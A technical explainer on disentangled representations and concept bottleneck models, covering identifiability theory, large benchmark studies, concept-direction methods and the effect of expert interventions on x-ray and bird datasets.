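The β-VAE needs data generated by a few factors, no more than it has latents. At least some of these factors should be independent. Higgins and colleagues allow others to depend on each other, and these can stay mixed together in their own latents. The factors should also vary smoothly, and each must affect the reconstruction enough to outweigh the KL penalty for encoding it. Even then, the latents match the factors only if the local structure of the data favours the right axes. Independence alone cannot identify the factors, as the theorem and the study of 12,000 models in the next section show.

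All of these are assumptions about data, and the latents describe data too. Suppose a β-VAE has learned a latent for the size of the discs, and a separate classifier sorts the same drawings into two groups. The latent shows that size varies in the drawings, but not that the classifier represents or uses size. Someone could change the latent, decode a drawing with a larger disc and give it to the classifier. If the classifier's answer changed, this would be evidence that it responds to size, or perhaps to blur that the decoder introduced, but it would not explain how the classifier computes its answer.

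Training a VAE on the classifier's activations instead of the drawings would examine the network more directly, but perpendicular axes represent superposition poorly. In the running example, a linear VAE could use at most two perpendicular directions for the three overlapping concepts, so it would fail for the same reason as PCA.

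## Why independence alone does not identify the factors

Suppose that the position and size of the discs are independent and that each, after rescaling, follows a standard normal distribution. A model could describe every disc by these two numbers, z₁ and z₂. It could also turn the axes by 45 degrees and use

u₁ = 0.707 z₁ − 0.707 z₂ and u₂ = 0.707 z₁ + 0.707 z₂.

The disc (1, 0) then has the code (0.707, 0.707), and moving a disc without resizing it changes both numbers. But u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal, because a rotation leaves this distribution unchanged, just as it left the β-VAE's prior unchanged. A decoder that first reverses the rotation draws the same discs with the same frequencies. More data cannot help us choose between the two descriptions, because both predict the same data.

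Statisticians call this the factor rotation problem. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains why it disappears for linear mixtures of non-Gaussian factors. If position and size are uniform, their joint distribution fills a square, and the rotation turns the square into a diamond. At the corner where u₁ is largest, u₂ must be zero, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) can therefore recover the factors of a linear mixture if at most one of them is Gaussian.

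### The theorem

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence does not identify even non-Gaussian factors when the mixing can be nonlinear. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) summarises their result: for any two random variables x₁ and x₂, there is a function of both that is independent of x₁. One such function is the percentile of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁. For the discs, let x₁ be the left edge and x₂ the right edge. The left edge and this percentile of the right edge are independent, and together they determine the disc, but neither is its position or size.

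Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a theorem about disentanglement. It has three premises:

- There are at least two factors, and they are independent, so their joint density is a product of separate densities.
- The process that turns factors into observations can be anything.
- The learner sees only the observations, without labels or other information about the factors.

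Under these premises, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but each coordinate of f(z) changes with every factor almost everywhere. The proof constructs these functions from the Gaussian case. For example, the two factors could be a disc's position and size, each uniform between 0 and 1, and one such disc could have position 0.84 and size 0.50.

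| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace each factor by its percentile, as a fraction | (0.84, 0.50) |
| Find the standard normal values at these percentiles | (1, 0) |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | (0.707, 0.707) |
| Reverse the first two steps | (0.76, 0.76) |

If the disc moves to position 0.50 and keeps its size, its new code is (0.50, 0.50), so both coordinates have changed. Rotating by any other angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees gives another mixed code with the same uniform distribution.

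A representation that is disentangled with respect to the factors z is entangled with respect to f(z), yet z and f(z) make the observations equally probable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even infinite data would not distinguish the two.

The second premise is the questionable one, because real images do not come from arbitrary processes. Disentanglement without labels is possible, but only if the method is biased toward certain solutions and the data are structured so that the solution it selects is the true one.

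### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well existing methods work in practice. They trained the β-VAE and five related methods on seven image datasets with known factors, using six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. This gave 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten latents, which they scored with six disentanglement metrics.

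On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 percent, and the remaining 41 percent came from the random seed. Even the best method and setting may therefore produce a poor model if the seed is unlucky. Runs with a bad setting often scored higher than unlucky runs with a good setting.

Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the KL divergence, had no consistent relationship with disentanglement, so users could not rely on them to recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing settings on a labelled dataset and using them elsewhere. The table shows how often the chosen model did at least as well as a randomly selected one. Chance would give about 50 percent.

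| Where the settings were chosen | Same metric | Different metric |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, different seed | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Different dataset | 59.3% | 54.9% |

Good settings hardly transfer, and even a setting that does transfer can't tell the user which seed to keep.

These methods are meant to make the latents independent. Training acts on noisy samples of the latents, but researchers usually take their noise-free means as the representation. In this comparison, stronger regularisation generally made the sampled latents less dependent on each other, but it made the means more dependent for every method except DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly.

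Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled representations make the factors easier to learn from few examples. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from each representation, and divided their accuracy with 100 training examples by their accuracy with 10,000. This ratio did not reliably rise with the disentanglement score. The result is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, since few of the models were well disentangled and the test did not cover other possible benefits such as fairness or interpretability.

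In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and found that the metrics differ systematically in both how they define disentanglement and how they estimate it.

Choosing a model without labels is still difficult. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* recommends training several models, matching their latents and combining the results. It also proposes a label-free index of how separately the latents affect the output, which agreed well with label-based scores in its experiments. Combining runs reduces the influence of the seed, but, as with sparse autoencoders, the runs may all learn the same wrong factors.

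### Useful structure in data and networks

The main reply to the theorem is that real data and networks have structure that favours the right solution. One example is the diagonal posterior of the β-VAE, which makes different latents change the output in perpendicular directions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that a similar property can replace independence. The result requires that changes in different factors always alter the observation in perpendicular directions, and that every combination of factor values can occur. Under these and some technical smoothness conditions, any two models that fit the data perfectly have the same factors, apart from their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each factor. The factors may be correlated.

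The discs satisfy the first requirement. Moving a white disc to the right brightens pixels at its right edge and darkens pixels at its left edge, while enlarging it brightens pixels at both edges. Multiplying the two changes pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero, so the changes are perpendicular. They are not perpendicular if the disc is described by its left and right edges, because moving either edge outwards also makes the disc taller, so the two changes overlap.

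The second requirement is necessary because several codes can meet the first. Simon and colleagues use the example of a ball on a rectangular field. Its location could be given by two distances along the sides or by a distance and an angle from one corner, and in both descriptions the two numbers have perpendicular effects. Only the two distances along the sides can take every combination of values, because some distances from the corner are possible at one angle but lie outside the field at another. On the bend of a running track, the second requirement would select distance and angle.

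Simon and colleagues tested the theory by training 720 normalising flows, networks that learn an invertible map between data and latents. Without a penalty for non-perpendicular effects, the flows fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. With the penalty, recovery was often close to perfect, and about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones. The data were synthetic and designed to meet the theorem's conditions, so the experiment supports the theorem but does not show that photographs meet those conditions.

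When the same team replaced the diagonal posterior of a β-VAE with a more flexible one, the model's DCI score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on the simple shapes and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each latent helps to predict only one factor. The drop agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' earlier experiment and suggests that the independent prior contributes less to disentanglement than its designers expected.

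This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the theorem covers arbitrary generative processes and Simon and colleagues restrict the process. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also replaces assumptions about the distribution of the factors with assumptions about how they act on the data, and extends some guarantees to non-invertible processes.

### Correlated factors

Correlated factors are a harder test for the β-VAE, because its prior treats the latents as independent. If height and foot length are both scaled to variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8, a model with a separate, independent latent for each would generate too many tall people with small feet. The sum and difference of the two measurements, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. A model with latents for "overall size" and "foot length relative to height" can therefore fit the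 data better than one with latents for height and foot length.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved this more generally in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. If the true factors are dependent and the prior is independent, a model can match the data distribution perfectly only if its latents are entangled. A better fit therefore favours entangled latents when the factors are correlated, whereas it gives no reason to prefer them when the factors are independent.

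Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models. In the unsupervised part of the study, they correlated two factors at a time and used the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues. The table shows how hard it was to separate object size from viewing angle in Shapes3D. A higher score means more entanglement, and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

| Correlation | Size and viewing angle | Median of other pairs |
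|---|---|---|
| Strong (σ = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Moderate (σ = 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak (σ = 0.7) | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The models could still separate weakly correlated factors, so their other biases do help. When two factors were strongly correlated, one latent typically encoded their common trend and another encoded deviations from it, as in the height example. Two other datasets showed the same effect, but it was much smaller. Even with entangled latents, a model could reconstruct objects with combinations of size and angle that were not in its training data.

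Träuble and colleagues reduced the entanglement after training. They froze the network, used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression from the two mixed latents to the two factors, and replaced the latents with the predictions. The score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 under strong correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 under moderate correlation. Linear regression can fail here when the factors have no natural order, as with colours, or when more than two latents are mixed.

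*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that correlated factors cannot be encoded in independent parts of a representation, even when every factor has a label. It proposes requiring conditional independence instead, which lets the parts share the correlation present in the data but no other information.

### What restores identifiability

Extra information can distinguish the original disc code from the rotated one. The table gives four examples, each with a quantity that differs between the two codes.

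| Extra information | Quantity | Original code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of discs that differ only in size | Number of latents that change | 1 | 2 |
| A label for images in which position has variance 4 and size has variance 1 | Covariance of the latents | 0 | 1.5 |
| Video in which successive positions correlate at 0.9 and successive sizes at 0.5 | Covariance of the first latent with the second latent one frame later | 0 | 0.2 |
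| Changes that usually affect one factor, such as an increase in size by 1 | Sum of absolute changes | 1 | 1.41 |

Paired examples are a form of weak supervision, because nobody has to label which factor changed. Träuble and colleagues tested an algorithm called Ada-GVAE, which estimates which latents the two images share and gives those latents the same posterior in both. The images in each pair differed in one random factor, and the pairs followed the correlations in the dataset. Disentanglement improved consistently and was often perfect on Shapes3D, even under strong correlation. This is a large improvement for little labelling effort, although someone still has to obtain pairs in which most factors stay fixed.

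The label in the second row is an auxiliary variable, meaning an extra observation that affects how the factors vary. It could be a class or a time period, and it doesn't have to describe any factor directly. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that nonlinear mixtures become identifiable if the factors are independent given the auxiliary variable and their distributions change enough with it. In the example, a second group of images in which both variances are 1 would not help by itself, because the rotated latents would also be uncorrelated in that group.

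Time can provide the missing information even without an auxiliary label. Hyvärinen's *Publications* lists two methods, from 2016 and 2017, that use the temporal structure of the factors. The first was the group's first nonlinear method with a proof of recovery. But the factors have to behave differently over time. If position and size both had a correlation of 0.5 between frames, the last entry in the third row would also be zero.

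Sparse change applies sparse coding to the differences between observations. In a video of a moving object, position may change in every frame while size, shape and colour stay the same. Describing the difference between two frames then takes one change in the original code but two in the rotated code. The method fails if factors usually change together, as distance and apparent size do when an object approaches the camera.

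### Class labels as extra information

An ordinary classifier also learns from extra information, because its training images have class labels. Zhou and Klindt show how much of the identifiability problem these labels can solve. Their model assumes that the probability of each class depends on the factors through linear scores: class a has the score wₐ·z, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The classifier computes its own scores vₐ·h from the activation h. If it predicts the true probabilities, then for any two classes a and b

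(vₐ − v_b)·h = (wₐ − w_b)·z.

The right side is linear in the factors, so the labels remove the nonlinear ambiguity. This explains the earlier result that the part of h that the classifier uses is a linear mixture of the factors.

The guarantee covers only as many directions as there are independent differences between the class scores. With two classes there is one such difference, so a network that sorts discs into large and small could encode position nonlinearly, or lose it, without affecting its loss. If the layer has fewer dimensions than there are differences, even the part of the encoding that the classifier uses is generally nonlinear. In simulations with eight differences, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones when the layer had two, four or six dimensions, and both reached almost the lowest possible loss with eight or ten.

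Zhou and Klindt then prove that the linear mixing can be removed in two settings. In a model where the class determines how the factors vary, each neuron follows a single factor if there are as many neurons as factors, both the factors and the activations are non-negative, and training favours small activations. In a model where the factors determine the class, sparse coding can recover the factors if they are sparse enough to meet the spark condition.

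Recovery was less complete in practice. When only one factor was active at a time, the factors that dictionary learning found had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones, and the correlation fell as more factors became active. Supervised sparse decoding recovered the factors almost perfectly at every sparsity level tested, so the activations still contained the information, and the difficulty was in learning the dictionary.

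The theorems also predict that readable neurons should have close counterparts in other networks. Zhou and Klindt found this tendency in all twelve comparisons between four image networks, and more weakly in language models. The tendency was not statistically significant in recordings from two monkeys (p = 0.10 and p = 0.31). Matching neurons are indirect evidence, since networks trained on similar images could also share mixed features.

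A network's training objective also matters outside image models. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) examined how easily a linear readout could recover the geometry of atoms from a trained model after removing information about their chemical composition. This depended more on how well the training task matched the property being recovered than on symmetry built into the architecture.

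### Searching for factors in a finished network

If a network's activations are a linear mixture of the factors, a researcher can try to undo the mixing without changing the network. Leemann and colleagues worked out when familiar methods are guaranteed to succeed. PCA works if the factors are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie along perpendicular directions. ICA works for any invertible mixing, but only if the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian.

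Two methods for correlated factors use gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects a proposed concept score. Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) selects scores that depend on separate sets of pixels. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) requires only that the scores' gradients be perpendicular, but it needs an additional condition on how the sizes of the gradients vary between images. Both methods assume that the true factors affect the image in the same way, through separate pixels for DMA and in perpendicular directions for IMA. They also assume that the network ignores image changes unrelated to the factors.

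Leemann and colleagues tested all four on a Shapes3D classifier with a six-dimensional layer. They correlated floor colour with background colour, and a smaller s again means a stronger correlation. The table shows DCI scores.

| Method | No correlation | s = 0.2 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| PCA | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| ICA | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
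| IMA | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DMA | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

ICA was clearly best when the factors were independent, but lost about half its score when they were correlated. DMA was best under correlation, but it led the next method by only 0.02 to 0.04, and its scores were far from 1. One reason may be that the class labels depended on only four of the six factors, so training put little pressure on the classifier to keep the other two, floor colour and object size, in a linear form.

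All four methods look for at most as many factors as the layer has dimensions, so none of them can handle superposition.

### Separating directions with known names

Erogullari and colleagues work with labelled concepts, such as the beards and neckties whose learned directions overlapped in the earlier example. For each concept, the standard method they start from fits

h ≈ t w + b,

where t is 1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others. The best direction w is half the difference between the average activations of the two groups, so it includes anything else that differs between them. Suppose that neckties and beards have perpendicular directions in the network, and that 60 percent of people with neckties have beards, compared with 10 percent of people without. The difference between the averages is then the full necktie direction plus half the beard direction.

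To separate the concepts, Erogullari and colleagues fit all the directions together and minimise

L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

L_CAV is the squared error of the fit above. The rows of C are the concept directions at unit length, so CCᵀ contains their cosine similarities, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty sums the squared similarities between different concepts, counting each pair twice, so a pair with a similarity of 0.5 adds 0.5 and a perpendicular pair adds nothing. The constant α sets the weight of this penalty. A weighted version can penalise chosen pairs more heavily.

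The experiments used two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, and two sets of images: CelebA photographs with 40 labelled attributes, and synthetic birds. In the bird images, each type of beak had a 70 percent chance of appearing with a particular type of tail. After 300 rounds of training, the directions were almost perpendicular in every case, while their average ability to rank images with a concept above images without it fell only slightly. For VGG16 on CelebA, separation and ranking were both good for α between 0.0001 and 1, but much larger values made ranking far worse. Results also varied by concept, with ranking improving for "pale skin" and getting worse for "young".

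Erogullari and colleagues ran a more demanding test, which measured the effect of removing a concept. They added a timestamp to 40 percent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair would learn to rely on it. They also added a white box to 50 percent of the images with a timestamp and 10 percent of those without. They then subtracted the timestamp direction from the trained classifier's activations.

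Subtracting the standard direction improved accuracy slightly on test images that all had timestamps but reduced it considerably on clean images. With the separated direction, the classifier did well on both. The standard direction probably contained part of the direction for blond hair, since nearly all timestamps were on photographs of blond people, so subtracting it removed information that the classifier needed. These accuracy results are better evidence than the similarity scores, because the penalty is designed to lower those scores.

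The method needs labels for every concept it separates, and it assumes that each concept has a linear direction and that the layer has many more dimensions than there are concepts. Perpendicular directions also don't make the concept scores independent. If most people with neckties have beards, the two scores will still be correlated across photographs, as they should be. The penalty instead makes it possible to change one score without changing the other.

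The strongest assumption is that the network's own directions for different concepts are perpendicular. In the running example, the directions for striped and red are 120 degrees apart. If a researcher labelled only these two, the penalty would pull the estimated directions towards 90 degrees apart and away from the ones the layer uses. In CelebA, the standard directions for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" are similar. Some of this similarity may come from the choice of photographs, but smiling also raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth. A perpendicular direction for "smiling" could therefore leave out part of what a smile looks like.

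## Concept bottlenecks: predicting through named concepts

Erogullari and colleagues looked for the directions of named concepts in a trained network. Koh and colleagues avoided this search by training a network to give each named concept its own number and compute its answer from those numbers alone.

### Two maps

A concept bottleneck model consists of two maps. The concept predictor g turns an input x into k scores, one for each concept on a fixed list. The answer predictor f turns these scores into the answer:

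ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ).

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to k numbers and adding a loss that pulls each number towards its concept label. The model needs these labels only during training.

In this example with invented numbers, a model grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3 using a linear answer predictor, which multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results. A radiologist notices that what the model scored as bone spurs is a flaw in the image and sets that score to 0.

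| Concept (invented numbers) | Weight | Predicted score | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint space narrowing | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bone spurs | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bone hardening | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Severity | | | 1.7 | | 0.7 |

This correction is called an intervention. It also explains the original grade, since 1.0 of the 1.7 came from bone spurs. The intervention changes a number in the model, not the knee, so a concept can be useful without causing the outcome it predicts. For example, Koh and colleagues note that swelling may predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the prediction.

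### Three ways to train the maps

Let L_C be the error of the concept scores, summed over the concepts, and L_Y the error of the answer. The true labels are c and y. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes:

- Independent: choose g to minimise L_C(g(x), c), and separately choose f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential: train g in the same way, then choose f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
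- Joint: choose f and g together to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

The constant λ sets the weight of the concepts in joint training. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training, and at λ = 0 it becomes ordinary training without concepts.

Another invented example shows how independent and sequential training differ. Suppose there is only one concept, the severity always equals that concept's true grade, and the concept predictor always returns half the true grade. For an x-ray with a true grade of 2, the correct severity is 2.

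| Training (invented numbers) | Learned answer predictor | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | ŷ = ĉ | 1 | 2 |
| Sequential | ŷ = 2ĉ | 2 | 4 |

In independent training, the answer predictor learns how true concepts relate to the answer, so corrections work well. But it can't compensate for the concept predictor's errors, because they don't appear in its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise that removes this mismatch. In the example, sequential training makes corrections work less well, because the answer predictor has adjusted to scores that are too low.

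Joint training can also change what the scores mean. Suppose that a sign missing from the concept list raises the severity of the same knee from 2 to 3. If the answer predictor is ŷ = ĉ and both losses are squared errors, the best score minimises

(ĉ − 3)² + λ(ĉ − 2)².

With λ = 1 the best score is 2.5, and with λ = 0.01 it is 2.99, almost a copy of the severity. Correcting the second score to the true grade of 2 makes the answer worse. This is leakage, which the next section covers. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested real models with a single concept in the bottleneck. Independent and sequential models predicted the answer about as well as a model given the true concept, but the joint model had learned more about the answer than the concept could provide.

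### Accuracy on x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues used knee x-rays from 4,172 patients, and the model predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3. The 10 concepts were joint space narrowing, bone spurs and bone hardening at different places in the knee. The bird photographs showed 200 species, and the 112 concepts included wing colour and beak shape. The answer predictor was a small nonlinear network for the x-rays and a linear classifier for the birds.

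In the table, x-ray errors are root mean square errors, and bird errors are the share of wrong predictions. For the standard models, Koh and colleagues measured concept errors with linear probes.

| Model | X-ray severity | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
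| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |

On the x-rays, the joint and sequential models were slightly better than the standard model, so Koh and colleagues' description of the bottlenecks as competitive is fair there. On the birds, the joint model made about 14 percent more errors than the standard one, and the other two bottleneck models made almost 40 percent more. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) still lists an accuracy gap to opaque models among the method's fundamental limitations.

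The x-ray task suits the method unusually well, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match the standard model, though each x-ray came with ten extra labels. Koh and colleagues analyse a linear case in which concepts help in this way. Let d be the number of input dimensions, and let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the answer. With a lot of training data, the independent model's excess error, meaning its error above the lowest possible, is at most

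((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

times that of the standard model. For 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions, σ_Y² = 9 and σ_C² = 1, this is about 0.11. The advantage disappears when the concepts are much noisier than the answer. The analysis also assumes that the input affects the answer only through the concepts.

Concepts can also make a model rely less on irrelevant parts of an image. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs, gave each species its own type of background, such as sky or grass, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard model misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, compared with 48.2 percent for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6 percent for the sequential one. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against several backgrounds in training and no single background predicts it well. Koh and colleagues do not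 expect every set of concepts to bring such a benefit.

### Correcting concepts

To test interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their labels, simulating an expert who makes no mistakes. They corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best, as in the invented example.

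A joint x-ray model trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1 got slightly worse when its concept scores were corrected to the true labels. Its scores matched the true concepts less closely, so the labels were unfamiliar inputs for its answer predictor. But concept accuracy doesn't fully determine how well corrections work. Corrections were less effective with a linear answer predictor than with a nonlinear one, even though the independent and sequential models predicted the concepts equally well with either.

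Some of the x-ray labels also make the test easier. For people who had never reached the usual threshold for arthritis in either knee, nobody had assessed eight of the ten concepts, and the dataset used zeros instead. Their "corrected" values for those eight concepts therefore follow from the severity grade rather than from a reading of the x-ray.

Correcting the bird concepts was more complicated because the sequential and joint answer predictors took unbounded scores as input, not probabilities. To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues had to replace its score with a typical high or low value from the training data. A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error before correction was 0.224, compared with 0.199 for the joint model that used scores.

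The effect of corrections also depends on which concepts are corrected. Koh and colleagues corrected groups of related bird concepts in random order. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) needed 43 corrections to halve the error on birds when they chose concepts at random, but 12 when they started with the concepts with the least certain predictions. On a dataset of skin diseases, corrections made the sequential and joint models worse however they chose the concepts.

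Real experts make mistakes, which can cancel the benefit. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts through a known rule. An ordinary network classified 88 percent of the robots correctly. The table shows the accuracy of a bottleneck whose concepts were exactly those in the rule.

| Who corrects | No correction | Up to one concept | All concepts |
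|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert who is right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% |

A fallible expert therefore helped more by checking one uncertain concept than by checking them all. It also mattered which concepts the mistakes affected. A language model that was right about 80 percent of the time achieved only 11 percent of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42 percent for the simulated expert. Most of the language model's errors were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

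In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested the method with 705 people. Participants classified either ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten photographs of sparrows by species, with two species to choose from. The model used six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
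|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were not significant in either task. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on the birds to 86 percent, barely significantly above the 79 percent for people given the answer alone (p = 0.049), but excluding such people made no difference for the emails. Those who used the feature may have been more motivated, though Bogani and colleagues doubt this explains the whole result. These results support corrections much less strongly than the simulations do.

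People also change concepts for reasons other than fixing errors. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports an expert study in which about half of the interventions corrected errors and the rest adjusted features. Participants intervened less over time, perhaps because they had learned how the model behaved or the novelty had worn off.

### What the bird labels hide

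The original bird dataset has concept labels for each photograph, but they are noisy because only one crowdworker labelled each image. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow got it. They also removed concepts present in fewer than 10 species, which left 112 of the original 312.

As a result, a bird can have the label for a red belly even if its belly is out of view, and males and females get the same labels even if they look different. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species labels agree with the labels for individual photographs in only about 82 percent of cases. Agreement was only 84 percent even for the labels that crowdworkers were most certain of. A model that reproduced the individual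 labels perfectly would therefore score about 82 percent on the species labels, compared with 97 percent for Koh and colleagues' models. Some of the disagreement comes from crowdworkers' mistakes, so a model that uses only visible concepts could score above 82 percent. But the gap is large, and such a model could not detect the colour of a hidden belly.

A model can instead recognise the species and infer its typical concepts. When concept labels are assigned per species, it could score 100 percent on the concepts by identifying the species and looking up its labels in a table. High concept accuracy on this dataset is therefore poor evidence that a model detects the concepts themselves.

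The labels for individual photographs also contain much less information about the species. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on these labels alone identified 37.5 percent of species correctly. Their joint bottleneck predicted 80 percent of concepts and 58 percent of species correctly when trained with individual labels, compared with 95 percent of concepts and 73 percent of species when trained with labels assigned by species.

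Species labels also make corrections look better. Shin and colleagues reduced the bird classification error to zero by correcting every concept, but each species has its own combination of labels, so the full set of corrections identifies the species.

Correcting a bird's concepts accurately can even cause an error. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model may misclassify a white-bellied tern if it predicts the belly colour correctly, and that a correction helps only if it changes the colour to black. They also studied setting concepts to zero when the relevant body part is out of view, as Koh and colleagues had done in their bird corrections. On photographs where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, this made the error more than seven times as high.

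Koh and colleagues acknowledged that their bird corrections were optimistic because they assumed that all birds of a species share the same concepts. The x-rays don't have this problem because each has its own labels. The bird data is nevertheless the most common test for the method, and Skirzyński and colleagues found it in 72 of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks.

### Four premises

A concept bottleneck requires someone to know the relevant concepts before training. This is easiest when experts already define the answer by a list of signs, as they do for arthritis. Bird identification has no such official list, and the 112 concepts used for it are a lot for a person to check.

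The concepts also need labels. Early work assumed that every training example had them, but Knab, Steinmann and colleagues note in *What's in the Bottle?* (2026) that this is rarely true. For a task with 100 concepts, someone has to add 100 extra labels to each example unless another model supplies them.

The concepts must also be sufficient for the task. Formally, the answer must be independent of the input once the concepts are known:

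y ⊥ x | c.

The model must then give two x-rays with the same concept values the same probability of each grade, even if the x-rays differ in other ways. In another experiment with the robots, the concept list covered only six of the ten foot shapes. Even with perfect corrections to every listed concept, the bottleneck remained about 2 percentage points below the ordinary network, because the corrections couldn't include the other four shapes.

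The method can be very effective when the concepts are enough to determine the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues also trained models to check completed Sudoku grids, using 27 concepts, one for the validity of each row, column and block. A grid is valid exactly when all 27 are true, and few real tasks have such an exact rule. The models could leave uncertain grids to a person but had to be right on 99 percent of the others. The bottleneck handled about 80 percent of clearly legible grids without help, while an ordinary network handled under 3 percent.

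Finally, the model must predict each concept from the right evidence. If the score for "striped wing" depends on the bird's head, a person who looks at the wing and corrects the score changes something other than what they intended. Saralajew and colleagues tested this with a bottleneck that computes each score from a single small patch of the image, so that they could see where the evidence was. The table shows how often that patch was near the body part that the concept describes.

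| Labels used in training | Head concepts | Body concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged by species | 80% | 18% |
| Separate for each photograph | 59% | 46% |

When concept labels were assigned by species, the model often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good clue to the species and the species determines all the labels. Labelling each image individually reduced the problem but did not remove it, and the model still rarely located tails and legs. Restricting which parts of an image a model can use is therefore not enough if training on the labels still rewards using the wrong part. Ordinary bottlenecks have even more opportunity to rely on the wrong part than this specially built model, because they can use the whole image.

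### When a network never learned the concept

Koh and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods can fail because they rely on the network having learned the concepts by itself. As evidence, they report that linear probes on the standard networks predicted the concepts less accurately than the bottlenecks did. On the x-rays, for example, the probes' predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true concepts, compared with 0.84 for the bottlenecks' predictions.

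This comparison is a good reason to train with concepts if the goal is a model that predicts them well. It doesn't show that the probes were wrong about the standard network. If that network grades knees without representing bone spurs, a probe for bone spurs should fail. A bottleneck model trained on the same x-rays would predict bone spurs, but it would be a different network.

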